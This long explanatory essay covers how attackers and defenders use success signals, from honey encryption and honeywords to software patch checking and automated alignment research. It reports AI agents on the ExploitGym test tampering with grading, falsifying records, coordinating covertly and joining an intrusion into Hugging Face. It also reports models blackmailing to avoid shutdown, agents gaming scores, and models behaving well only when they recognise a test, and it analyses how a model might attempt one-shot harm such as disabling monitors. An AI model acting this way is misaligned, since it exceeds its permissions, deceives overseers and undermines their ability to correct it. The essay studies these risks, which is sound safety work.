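In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while working on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages.

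METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any of their tasks. Submitting it would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a model would examine the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, although OpenAI had not set up any such check.

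The agents therefore had an exploit that worked and didn't recognize it. They spent the next few days trying to falsify their records, replace the programs they were supposed to attack, or tamper with the grading. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked rather than finding legitimate solutions. They had found nothing useful about the scorer by July 12, when many of the runs suddenly ended.

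This conclusion rests on the agents' messages and written reasoning, which are unusually direct evidence of motive. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records and only six days at OpenAI, so they had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes. The agents' beliefs about the scorer are clearer than their individual reasons for joining the attack.

An agent that stops running after it submits its answer can't learn from the result, but the others in its group can. Some agents set up automatic messages to send the others information about the scorer after their own submissions. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, and recruiters looked for volunteers among agents that had little time left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Each agent had only one attempt, but by sharing results the group could use feedback from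 earlier attempts to guide later ones.

### One chance and no feedback

Suppose a model has only one opportunity to do something seriously harmful, such as disabling the systems that monitor it. It can't rehearse, and if it fails, its developers will stop it from trying again. It can compare any number of plans, but it has to choose between them by predicting their results.

The precision formula shows how much an approved plan's chance of success depends on the accuracy of those predictions. Suppose that one plan in 100 would work, and that the model approves 90 percent of the plans that would work. If it also approves 10 percent of the plans that would fail, an approved plan has only an 8 percent chance of success. If it approves just one in 1,000 of the plans that would fail, the chance is 90 percent. As in any search, considering more plans doesn't make an approved one more reliable.

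This constraint is probably severe. The outcome may depend on facts that the defenders keep secret or have recently changed. A plan may also involve several steps, and one wrong prediction can ruin it. The ExploitGym agents had days to work, hundreds of collaborators and a published description of their test, but they still got a basic fact about the grader wrong. Their mistake made them too cautious, but the opposite mistake would have been just as easy to make and would have exposed them.

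A model that can estimate how uncertain its predictions are may choose not to act. If the penalty for failure is nine times the reward for success, acting makes sense only when the model estimates a more than 90 percent chance of success.

On the other hand, people sometimes succeed at things they have never tried. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima in 1945 without having tested the complete design, because physicists were confident that it would work. They were less sure of the more complicated plutonium bomb, so they tested one first. People can be confident in something untried if they have experience with its parts, and a model may have a lot of such experience. Training gives it feedback on millions of attempts at programming and other work, and a harmful act might consist mostly of steps it has practised for legitimate reasons.

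The model may also be able to gather information before it commits itself. It could learn from ordinary work which actions attract attention, and it might build a copy of part of the system to experiment on. Those experiments would restore some of the advantages of offline search, to the extent that the copy resembled the original.

A model also usually runs in many copies. If they can communicate, the rest can learn from one copy's failure, as the ExploitGym agents did, unless the failure alerts the developers first. Copies that can't communicate still get more chances, but they are likely to share mistaken beliefs, so they may all fail in the same way.

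Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on the act. Having only one chance severely limits a model if success depends on details of the defences that it can't safely learn. It limits the model much less if the act consists of familiar steps on a well-understood system, and this limit will weaken as models get better at prediction. A model with only one chance is also less likely to succeed, but it may still try. METR saw agents try to read the answers to programming problems when no answers were available, probably out of a habit formed in training. A model that acts from habit or overestimates its chances may attempt something harmful without good reason to expect success, and can do damage even if it fails.

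## Hiding the success signal from an attacker

An AI model with only one chance to act lacks feedback because of its circumstances, but a defender can sometimes deprive an attacker of feedback on purpose. The attacker can still make as many attempts, and some may work, but the attacker can't tell which. The one-time pad hides success completely, but it needs a random key as long as the message, and most people protect their data with a short password.

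### Honey encryption

Someone who steals a password-protected file can try millions of likely passwords on it offline. With ordinary encryption, the attacker can recognize wrong passwords because they produce gibberish. If the file contains a 16-digit credit card number, the chance that a wrong password produces 16 digits is less than one in 10^22. *Honey Encryption* (Juels and Ristenpart, 2014) proposed a method that makes every wrong password produce a plausible message.

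This example adapts one from Juels and Ristenpart's slides. Suppose a message always names one of three meeting places. It names the station half of the time, and the park and the museum a quarter of the time each.

1. The designers divide the four possible two-bit codes among the places according to how often each occurs. The station gets 00 and 01, the park gets 10 and the museum gets 11.
2. To encrypt "station", the program picks one of the station's codes at random, say 01.
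3. The program turns the sender's password into two more bits, say 11, and flips each bit of the code where the password has a 1. This changes 01 to 10, which the program stores.
4. To decrypt, the program turns whatever password it receives into two bits, flips the stored bits in the same way and looks up the place.

| Bits from the password | Code after flipping | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (the right password) | 01 | station |
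| 10 | 00 | station |
| 01 | 11 | museum |
| 00 | 10 | park |

A thief who tries a million passwords will get "station" about 500,000 times and each of the other two places about 250,000 times. Anyone who knew the sender's habits could have predicted this without the file.

Real applications have far more possible messages than likely passwords. The account number within a credit card number usually has nine digits, which allows a billion possibilities. About 1 percent of users choose the most common password. Juels and Ristenpart prove that, in this case, even an attacker with unlimited computing power has about a 1 percent chance of recovering the account number. The attacker could do as well by trying the most common password once and accepting the result.

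This protection fails if the attacker has another way to check the results. For example, some secret keys for logging in to servers consist of two prime numbers. If wrong passwords produced arbitrary numbers, an attacker could discard nearly all of them by testing whether they were prime, so Juels and Ristenpart designed the encoding so that wrong passwords also produce primes. An attacker who has the matching public key can still use it to find the right pair. A follow-up paper, *Honey encryption beyond message recovery security*, proves that an attacker with unlimited computing power can always recover the message after obtaining a few encryptions of messages they already know.

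Password managers are a harder case, because each wrong master password has to produce a believable collection of one person's passwords. In *Practically Secure Honey Password Vaults*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) assembled about 64 million such collections from leaked data and trained classifiers to tell real ones from decoys. The best classifiers were right 84 to 96 percent of the time on decoys from earlier designs, but at most 64 percent on decoys from the researchers' own design. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

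They also measured how many accounts a thief could get into by trying the passwords on websites. With 1,000 tries, the thief got into an average of 0.51 accounts under the new design, only slightly fewer than under an earlier one. Two further measures reduced the average to 0.11. One was to add fake accounts that raise an alarm when anyone tries to log in to them. The other was to leave passwords unencrypted for websites that allow unlimited login attempts. Otherwise, a thief could use such a website to test every candidate collection, and so find all the other passwords.

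### Honeywords

A website can also hide real passwords among decoys. Sites normally store each password in a scrambled form, which a thief can often reverse by guessing. In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed storing 20 scrambled passwords for each user, 19 of them decoys. A separate, well-protected server records only the position of the real one. When somebody enters any of the 20, the site checks its position against that record, and a decoy sets off an alarm.

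If the decoys are perfectly convincing, a thief who has unscrambled all 20 passwords has a 5 percent chance of picking the real one and a 95 percent chance of revealing the theft. The chance of getting into three accounts without an alarm is one in 8,000. Even poor decoys can protect a site against large-scale theft. If each login has only a 25 percent chance of setting off the alarm, a thief has about a 6 percent chance of getting through ten logins unnoticed.

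A thief can improve these odds by comparing how likely a person is to choose each password with how likely the site's program is to generate it. The best guess is the password with the highest ratio of the first likelihood to the second. This ratio plays the same role as t/f, the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. For example, a password that quotes one of Newton's laws almost certainly came from a person.

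Decoys that closely resemble the real password are harder to rule out, but they make it easier to cause false alarms. If the decoys differ from the real password only in the last two digits, anyone who knows the real password, including the user, can guess at the decoys. Each guess has a 19 percent chance of hitting one and setting off a false alarm that the site's passwords have been stolen.

In *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2024) studied this trade-off for thieves who already know the same users' passwords at other sites. This assumption is realistic because criminals were trading more than 15 billion sets of login details by 2020. When users had chosen their own passwords, every method the researchers tested either let the thief pick out the real password much too often or made false alarms too easy to cause.

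### Uniform error messages

The most familiar way to hide a success signal is to make error messages less specific. MITRE, a US research organization that catalogues software weaknesses, gives the example of a login page that reports "unknown username" for some failures and "incorrect password" for others. It recommends using the same message for both.

Separate messages for a wrong username and a wrong password help an attacker the way clicks help someone opening a combination lock. If the attacker has lists of 1,000 possible usernames and 1,000 possible passwords, and only one username on the list exists, separate messages cut the search from up to a million tries to at most 2,000.

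### Limiting what a score reveals

Some organizations can't withhold feedback because their users need it. Kaggle, for example, runs machine learning competitions in which participants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The correct answers are hidden, but each score reveals a little about them. After enough submissions, a participant can raise their score by fitting their predictions to the hidden answers, without getting better at prediction.

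*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that this takes little skill. The participant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the sets that score above 50 percent, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden answers and 400 random submissions, the combined set should score about 57 percent, but it would still score 50 percent on new questions.

Their solution, the Ladder mechanism, displays only the participant's best result so far, and updates it only if a new submission beats it by a set margin. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and the displayed error rate is 0.30. A submission with an error rate of 0.295 leaves the display at 0.30. One with 0.284 changes it to 0.28, because the mechanism rounds results to the nearest multiple of the margin.

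Blum and Hardt prove a limit on what they call the leaderboard error. After each submission, take the difference between the displayed error rate and the lowest true error rate of any submission so far, where the true rate is the one expected on new data of the same kind. The leaderboard error is the largest such difference during the competition. With k submissions and n hidden answers, it is very likely to be at most a constant times

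(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

When scores are nearly exact, as Kaggle's were, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden answers. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 can therefore multiply the error by 10, but with 4,000 hidden answers it raises the Ladder's limit on the error by only about 11 percent.

The proof works by counting what a participant can learn. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.01 the displayed error rate can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. For every other submission, the participant learns only that it did not improve enough.

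The guarantee covers only the best result, so most submissions never get an accurate score of their own. It is also loose for small competitions. With 4,000 hidden answers and 10,000 submissions, it allows a leaderboard error of about 0.24, though the mechanism showed only a small bias in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack. The guarantee also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

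### Substitute signals

A login page can use the same error message for every failure and still reveal which usernames exist. In Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models, a failed sign-in took roughly 150 milliseconds if the account existed and 5 milliseconds if it didn't. Checking a password is deliberately slow, and the program skipped the check when there was no account. The developers fixed this by making the program check a dummy password in those cases, which reduced the ratio between the two times from at least 20 to about 1.03.

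Adding a random delay of up to a second to each reply would have been less effective. An attacker who averaged 100 replies for each username would reduce the random variation to about 29 milliseconds, making the 145-millisecond difference obvious. In general, an attacker needs about 100 times as many observations to detect a signal that is ten times fainter, and repetition fails completely only if there is no signal.

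Defenders may fail to close a known leak everywhere. In 1998 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could decrypt messages if a server responded differently to valid and invalid ones. Internet standards then defined countermeasures. Twenty years later, *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* (Böck, Somorovsky and Young, 2018) found that almost a third of the 100 most popular web domains were still vulnerable. Böck and colleagues recommended abandoning the encryption scheme, which would remove the flaw as well as the signal.

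Attackers can also get the success signal from a different system. Juels and Rivest note that a thief with 20 candidate passwords can try them at another site where the user may have the same password. That site treats the decoys as ordinary wrong guesses, so no alarm goes off. If the user did reuse the password, the thief needs 10.5 tries on average to find it. Even if the real target gives only vague error messages, an attacker can often buy a copy of a widely sold product and watch what happens inside it, as did the group that tested its exploits on security products in its own laboratory.

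Some attackers can learn from the consequences whether they succeeded. A thief who can't tell which card number is real can try to buy something with each one. An attacker who has planted training data can test the model once the developer releases it.

### Hidden gradients

The best-documented defences that hid a signal without removing the weakness come from image recognition. An attacker can often make a model misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Attackers usually find such a change by following the gradient, which shows how each small alteration would affect the model's error. The gradient is a graded success signal, and many proposed defences relied on making it missing, random or misleading.

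In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted by a leading conference that year. Seven relied on this effect, and the researchers defeated six of them completely and one partly by finding substitutes for the hidden gradients. The better of the other two still classified 47 percent of the altered images correctly. Its designers had trained the model on altered images, which made successful attacks rarer rather than harder to find.

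The paper also describes signs that a defence is hiding the signal. For example, an attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it. If the attacker with full access does worse, the gradients it uses are probably misleading.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defences for AI systems that retrieve documents, reports that a later group examined thirteen more defences, found the same problem, and concluded that testers must assume an attacker who knows how a defence works and can adapt to it. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) reports that researchers now consider testing defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that can reveal hidden gradients, an unwritten rule.

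A signal can also disappear by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that some models that read ballot marks were so confident that rounding errors reduced their gradients to zero. Ordinary tests would have made these models look safer than they were.

Some defences that survive gradient-based attacks do offer real protection, however. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before it reaches the model. One failed when attackers stopped relying on its true gradients, but two that produced especially realistic images lost little accuracy.

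### The costs of secrecy

Honest users often need the same information as attackers. Someone who mistypes the password for a honey-encrypted card number gets a false number and may not notice. The program could store a check digit that catches nine out of ten mistyped passwords, but it would also let a thief discard nine out of ten wrong guesses. Similarly, a person who has forgotten which username they chose gets no help from an error message that is the same for a wrong username and a wrong password.

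Defenders disagree about whether hiding the signal is worth that drawback. In *Security problem*, a user called d0rkpress (2018) complained that WordPress, a popular program for running websites, revealed whether a username existed. WordPress's published policy was that disclosing usernames is not a security issue. This is reasonable if passwords are strong and the site limits login attempts, since usernames are often public anyway. It is less reasonable for a site where merely having an account is sensitive, such as a clinic's.

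The Ladder mechanism shows that limiting feedback can do very little harm to honest users. Blum and Hardt applied a version of it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, and the rankings hardly changed. The differences among the top ten were too small to be statistically significant. But a participant who makes many small improvements may see no sign of progress until their combined gain exceeds the margin.

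Hiding the success signal can do more harm when outsiders are looking for faults. Hiding the tests from programming agents nearly eliminated cheating but also made their honest work worse. False answers that sound harmful mislead safety testers as well as attackers. Defenders of models with hidden gradients wrongly took the failure of their own attacks as evidence that the models were secure. Hiding the signal also leaves the flaw in the system, and an attacker who gets a signal from somewhere else can still exploit it.

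### Safety or delay

Hiding the signal can provide lasting protection if it relies on a secret the defender chose at random and can replace. Honeywords can protect a site even if an attacker knows the whole design, as long as the attacker doesn't know which password is real for each user. If that information leaks, the site can have its users choose new passwords. Huang and colleagues assume that attackers know how a site generates its decoys, in line with a general rule against relying on secret designs. A software flaw is a much worse secret to rely on, because it is the same in every copy of the software and the defender can't replace it without fixing it.

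The defender also has to control every remaining way of testing an attempt. Suppose honey encryption leaves a thief with 10,000 equally likely card numbers. If the bank blocks the thief after three failures, the odds are as poor as those of the bank-card thief who gets three guesses at a code. But if even one online shop allows unlimited tries, the thief will eventually find the right number.

Where attackers can copy the target, average many faint observations or wait for consequences, hiding the signal only makes the search slower or more expensive. This can be enough if the secret soon loses its value. America's silence about the Japanese balloon bombs had to last only until the end of the war, although it also left the picnickers in Oregon without a warning. Delay also helps if the defender spends the time on repairs. If attackers need three months to find a flaw because error messages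 are vague, and the company fixes it in two, the secrecy has prevented an attack, but if nobody at the company is looking for the flaw, the attack will come later.

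## Defenders' search: recognizing a fix or a safe system

A company that looks for flaws in its own software is also running a search, trying test inputs and candidate repairs. It can use the same success signal as an attacker to recognize a flaw, but confirming that no flaw remains is harder.

### One flaw or none

A single failing input proves that a program has a flaw, but the claim that it has no flaw covers every possible input, so it can still be false after a million successful tests. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

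Slides from a course at the University of Waterloo show how testing can miss code. In their example, part of a program runs only if a hash of the input (a scrambled number calculated from it) equals 10. If the hash has 32 bits, a random input reaches that part about one time in 4.3 billion. A million random tests have about a 0.02 percent chance of running it at least once.

Passing tests provides some evidence that a program is safe. If a program fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that N random tests all pass, (1 − p)^N, falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/N. After a million passes, the program is unlikely to fail on more than three in a million inputs. This is reassuring if users' inputs resemble the tests, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and needs only one that fails.

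The framework in *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) starts from a list of properties that a system should have. A property counts as unverified until someone proves it, however many tests it has passed. Every real violation is among the unverified properties, but there may be no violations, so a long list of unverified properties doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

Attackers and defenders can both use a crash to recognize a flaw. In August 2025, seven teams' AI systems competed in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, searching open-source projects for about 143 hours without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems found 25 previously unknown flaws in addition to those the organizers had planted. An attacker with the same systems could have found the same flaws and might have needed only one. The defenders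 needed 25 repairs, and the systems produced 12.

Defenders only have to find the flaws that attackers could find. If both sides use similar tools and the defenders search first, they can remove much of what the attackers would have found. But they have to be very thorough. If defenders have an independent 95 percent chance of removing each of 25 flaws, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one remains.

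### Patches that only stop the crash

The obvious way to test a patch is to run the input that used to crash the program and then the project's usual tests. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a system for repairing software, calls a patch that passes both "plausible", to distinguish it from a correct one.

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference by having two AI agents try to repair the competition's 63 planted flaws. Experts then read every patch that passed all the automatic checks and rejected 20 of the 53 from Claude Code and 26 of the 57 from a simpler agent.

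| What was wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| It treated a symptom | The patch limited how often a loop could run, without correcting the error that made it endless |
| It was incomplete | The patch changed the files named in the crash report but missed a combined copy of the code |
| It changed the program's behaviour | An image program stopped crashing but gave edges the wrong colours |
| It added a bug | The patch removed an instruction that released memory, so the program gradually used more of it |

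The more accurate finalists got 16 to 21 percent of their patches wrong. They typically tried several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program or had a language model review the patch. Even so, *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, reports plausible patches for 42 flaws, of which the organizers accepted 31, a rejection rate of 26 percent. Zhang and colleagues put the system's error rate at 16 percent, apparently because they counted patches differently.

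Those agents used models from 2025. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones and gives an example from mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. The mruby compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. The compiler should pack the arguments of a function call into an array if there are 15 or more, but in one situation it miscounted and left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory it shouldn't have.

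The developers corrected the compiler's count. An AI agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, where the crash had occurred, to confirm that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, which had been the success signal, but left the flaw in place. A similar operation still triggered the same fault, and if the first argument happened to be an array, the program passed the new check and silently used the wrong arguments.

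Shen and colleagues built a benchmark of 213 repair tasks to catch patches like this. They moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code, because about a quarter of the patches on an earlier benchmark closely resembled the developers' published ones. The table shows how the three best agents did as the checks became stricter.

| Requirement | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
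| The original input no longer causes a crash | more than 97% |
| Related inputs no longer cause one either | 75–82% |
| The program also behaves correctly on ordinary inputs and tests | about half |

The first check overstated the share of tasks solved for all 11 agents in the study, by an average factor of 1.83, so only about 55 percent of the patches that passed it were sound. An agent that keeps revising its patch until the crash stops will often end up with an unsound one.

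The benchmark is harder than ordinary repair work because the researchers chose flaws whose causes lay away from the crash site. Its strictest check also compares each patched program with a correctly repaired one, which a defender doesn't have. A defender can instead compare the patched program with the unpatched one on inputs that never caused a crash. In mruby, that would miss part of the fault, because the unpatched program already handled some of those inputs wrongly.

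### Proof and what it leaves open

A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification for every input. Someone first writes the specification in a formal language. A person or an AI system then searches for a proof, and a small program checks each step. The checker almost never accepts a false proof, so more attempts remain useful no matter how unreliable their source is.

Researchers have done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, under stated assumptions about the hardware and other matters. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* points out that this does not rule out proofs about particular programs. A defender can reject any program that comes without a proof.

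A proof doesn't show that the specification is right. For example, the specification for a sorting program might require the output to be in ascending order but forget to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that specification. The Waterloo slides state the principle as "You can only verify what you have specified". They also quote the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned readers of some code that "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

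Proving the properties that are easy to specify may also remove only part of the danger. A proof that curl never misuses memory would probably have ruled out about a sixth of the vulnerabilities its developers confirmed this year. Ruling out the others would have required further specifications, each written by someone who had thought of that kind of mistake.

### Is checking easier than producing?

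Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, has the same problem, but with a much vaguer specification. Many plans would have AI systems do the research and people check the results, which helps only if checking is easier than doing the work. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano debated whether checking is easier in Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* and the comments below it.

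Wentworth argues that people get the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one from problems such as guessing a password, where answers are easy to check. The idea is then circular, because it applies only to problems already known to be easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is that it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop.

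Christiano replies that someone who delegates work doesn't have to judge every possible program, because they can send back anything they can't follow and ask for a clearer version. In everyday life, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a related result, that finding sound statements about programs is harder than checking given ones. Their result applies only to statements that are already precise.

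Wentworth answers that reviewing is easy because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper. Checking is hard when the checker must cover every case, especially when an adversary is looking for the one the checker will miss.

Christiano counters that if errors carried the same penalty in research, nobody would write papers either. It is very hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, but usually easy to verify a correct claim that it does. AI systems could therefore look for faults in one another's work and show them to people. Christiano looked at entries from a contest for writing deceptively faulty code and found that laypeople could quickly recognize the trick once someone pointed it out. Wentworth considers this weak evidence, since people would mostly fail to notice the cases that are hard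 to recognize. But Christiano says that in software, a person who can't follow the argument for a flaw can still watch the attack succeed.

Christiano is right about claims that a fault exists, and Wentworth is right about claims that no fault exists. Another participant asked how seeing one fault after another could ever show that none remained. It can only if the critics would find nearly all of them. Suppose a design has ten faults and a critic has a 90 percent chance of finding each one. One critic finds all ten 35 percent of the time, and three independent critics together find all ten 99 percent of the time. But if every critic misses the same tenth of possible faults, adding critics can't raise the chance of finding all ten above 35 percent.

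*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) provides some evidence on how good such critics are. It introduces a test, HackBench, and finds that current AI research agents can't locate exploits of a scoring system well enough. This currently limits Christiano's proposal, though better agents could remove the limit.

### Alignment research with a score

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the parts of alignment research that are easy to evaluate from the rest, and is most optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or formal methods. A 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, adds a second step, using that work to help automate the conceptual research that experiments can't settle.

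Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried the first step in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, which imitates people supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker model, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent a week adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

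The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On programming questions, they grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups were more reliable. The researchers therefore ran the main search on a third dataset, of people's preferences between two chat responses. When the researchers transferred the best method to the other two datasets, it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Another of the agents' methods gave no clear improvement in a trial on a full-sized Claude model.

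The search was possible because the researchers had the correct answers and could hide them from the agents. People who supervise an AI system that knows more than they do won't have correct answers to check it against. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

A larger study suggests that a good evaluation needs more than one benchmark. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten faults, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents tried to improve several benchmarks at once, and the score fell to zero if any of them failed to improve. For all ten faults, the best method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. It usually helped in Petri too, an audit in which one AI model invents situations to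 provoke bad behaviour in another. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

The agents' best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers, although the researchers could not revise theirs. The best score for each fault was chosen from about 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it somewhat. A monitor caught agents cheating in 2.4 percent of the attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

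As with software patches, it was harder to check whether the repair had damaged something else. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities. A companion post, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that scores for following instructions still fell in all ten cases, by up to 12 points. Each method passed because its fall was small enough to be chance. But if the methods had no real effect on this ability, all ten scores would fall only about one time in 1,000.

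The post also describes a trial on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5, which is slightly less capable, designed training data that raised the model's score on the Petri audit to 65 percent. The released model, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score directly, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

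### When only the test score improves

Anthropic ran into this problem with its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate of bad behaviour on the test fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more such examples it fell to about 1 percent.

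However, training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Such training resembles the mruby patch, which stopped the reported crash but left the underlying fault. Anthropic had used this kind of data to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training data.

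A different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, produced the same improvement on the test with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model had the best overall result in the audit. The test score was also more informative because the training examples differed from the test, so the model could not have done well just by learning what to do in the kind of scenario the test uses.

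Good behaviour on a test can also have more than one explanation. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models generalized to different values. A test that covers only situations like those in training could easily miss such a difference.

The signal is even weaker if a model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5 percent of real situations but behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, which it does 90 percent of the time. It will then misbehave in only 0.5 percent of tests. Training that made it recognize 99 percent of tests would cut the measured rate by another factor of ten without changing its behaviour outside them. A search that keeps whatever lowers the measured rate would keep this training. For this reason,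 Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made their larger models more aware of being evaluated.

Automated researchers may accidentally reveal to a model that it is being tested. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model under test can read the name. They also note that models can recognize who wrote a text from clues that a human reviewer wouldn't think to check.

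### How much of the attacker's advantage carries over

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make the best case that alignment is in an even worse position than software security. A defender can attack a copy of a program, but developers can't safely give a powerful AI system the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it will. They must instead use substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, then judge what the results imply. If they train research agents to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that reviewers don't catch.

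Combining evidence is also difficult because studies may share a doubtful assumption. If five studies each have a 10 percent chance of being misleading, all five will mislead only one time in 100,000 if they are independent, but could all mislead one time in ten if they depend on the same assumption. Physicists eventually dropped the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, because experiments kept contradicting it. An AI developer who relies on a mistaken safety assessment may not see contradicting evidence until the system is in use.

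The developers may also have chosen the wrong property to test. In a discussion of the paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a commenter pointed out that aircraft have flown into terrain while their autopilots worked exactly as specified.

Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try but argues that researchers can learn from experiments and failures before then. Carlsmith, in a comment on the essay about automation, compares much of alignment research to biology or physics, where people have a fairly good record of judging results. Alignment training can also carry over to new situations. OpenAI found in 2026 that rewarding beneficial traits in one domain improved behaviour in seemingly unrelated ones, as judged by graders that were not used in the training. The resulting models were also harder to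 push towards harmful behaviour.

Another advantage defenders have is that they decide what to build. Many websites don't let users post raw HTML, the code that web pages are made of, because it is hard to verify that a piece of it is harmless. They accept a simpler format that is easier to check. AI developers can likewise limit a system's access, retrain it or withhold it. A model with one chance to do serious harm has the same difficulty as the developers, because it can't test its plan either.

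How much of the attacker's advantage carries over seems to depend mainly on whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. If it doesn't, its faults are like ordinary bugs, and varied tests give a fair estimate of how often it will misbehave in similar situations. The results on the ten measurable faults also suggest that AI agents can already do much of the repair work. If the model does behave differently, its developers are worse off than someone defending a program against hackers, because the model sees the tests and can choose to pass them. The 3/N rule then no longer applies, and even a million passes would be little evidence of how the model behaves when it believes it isn't being tested.
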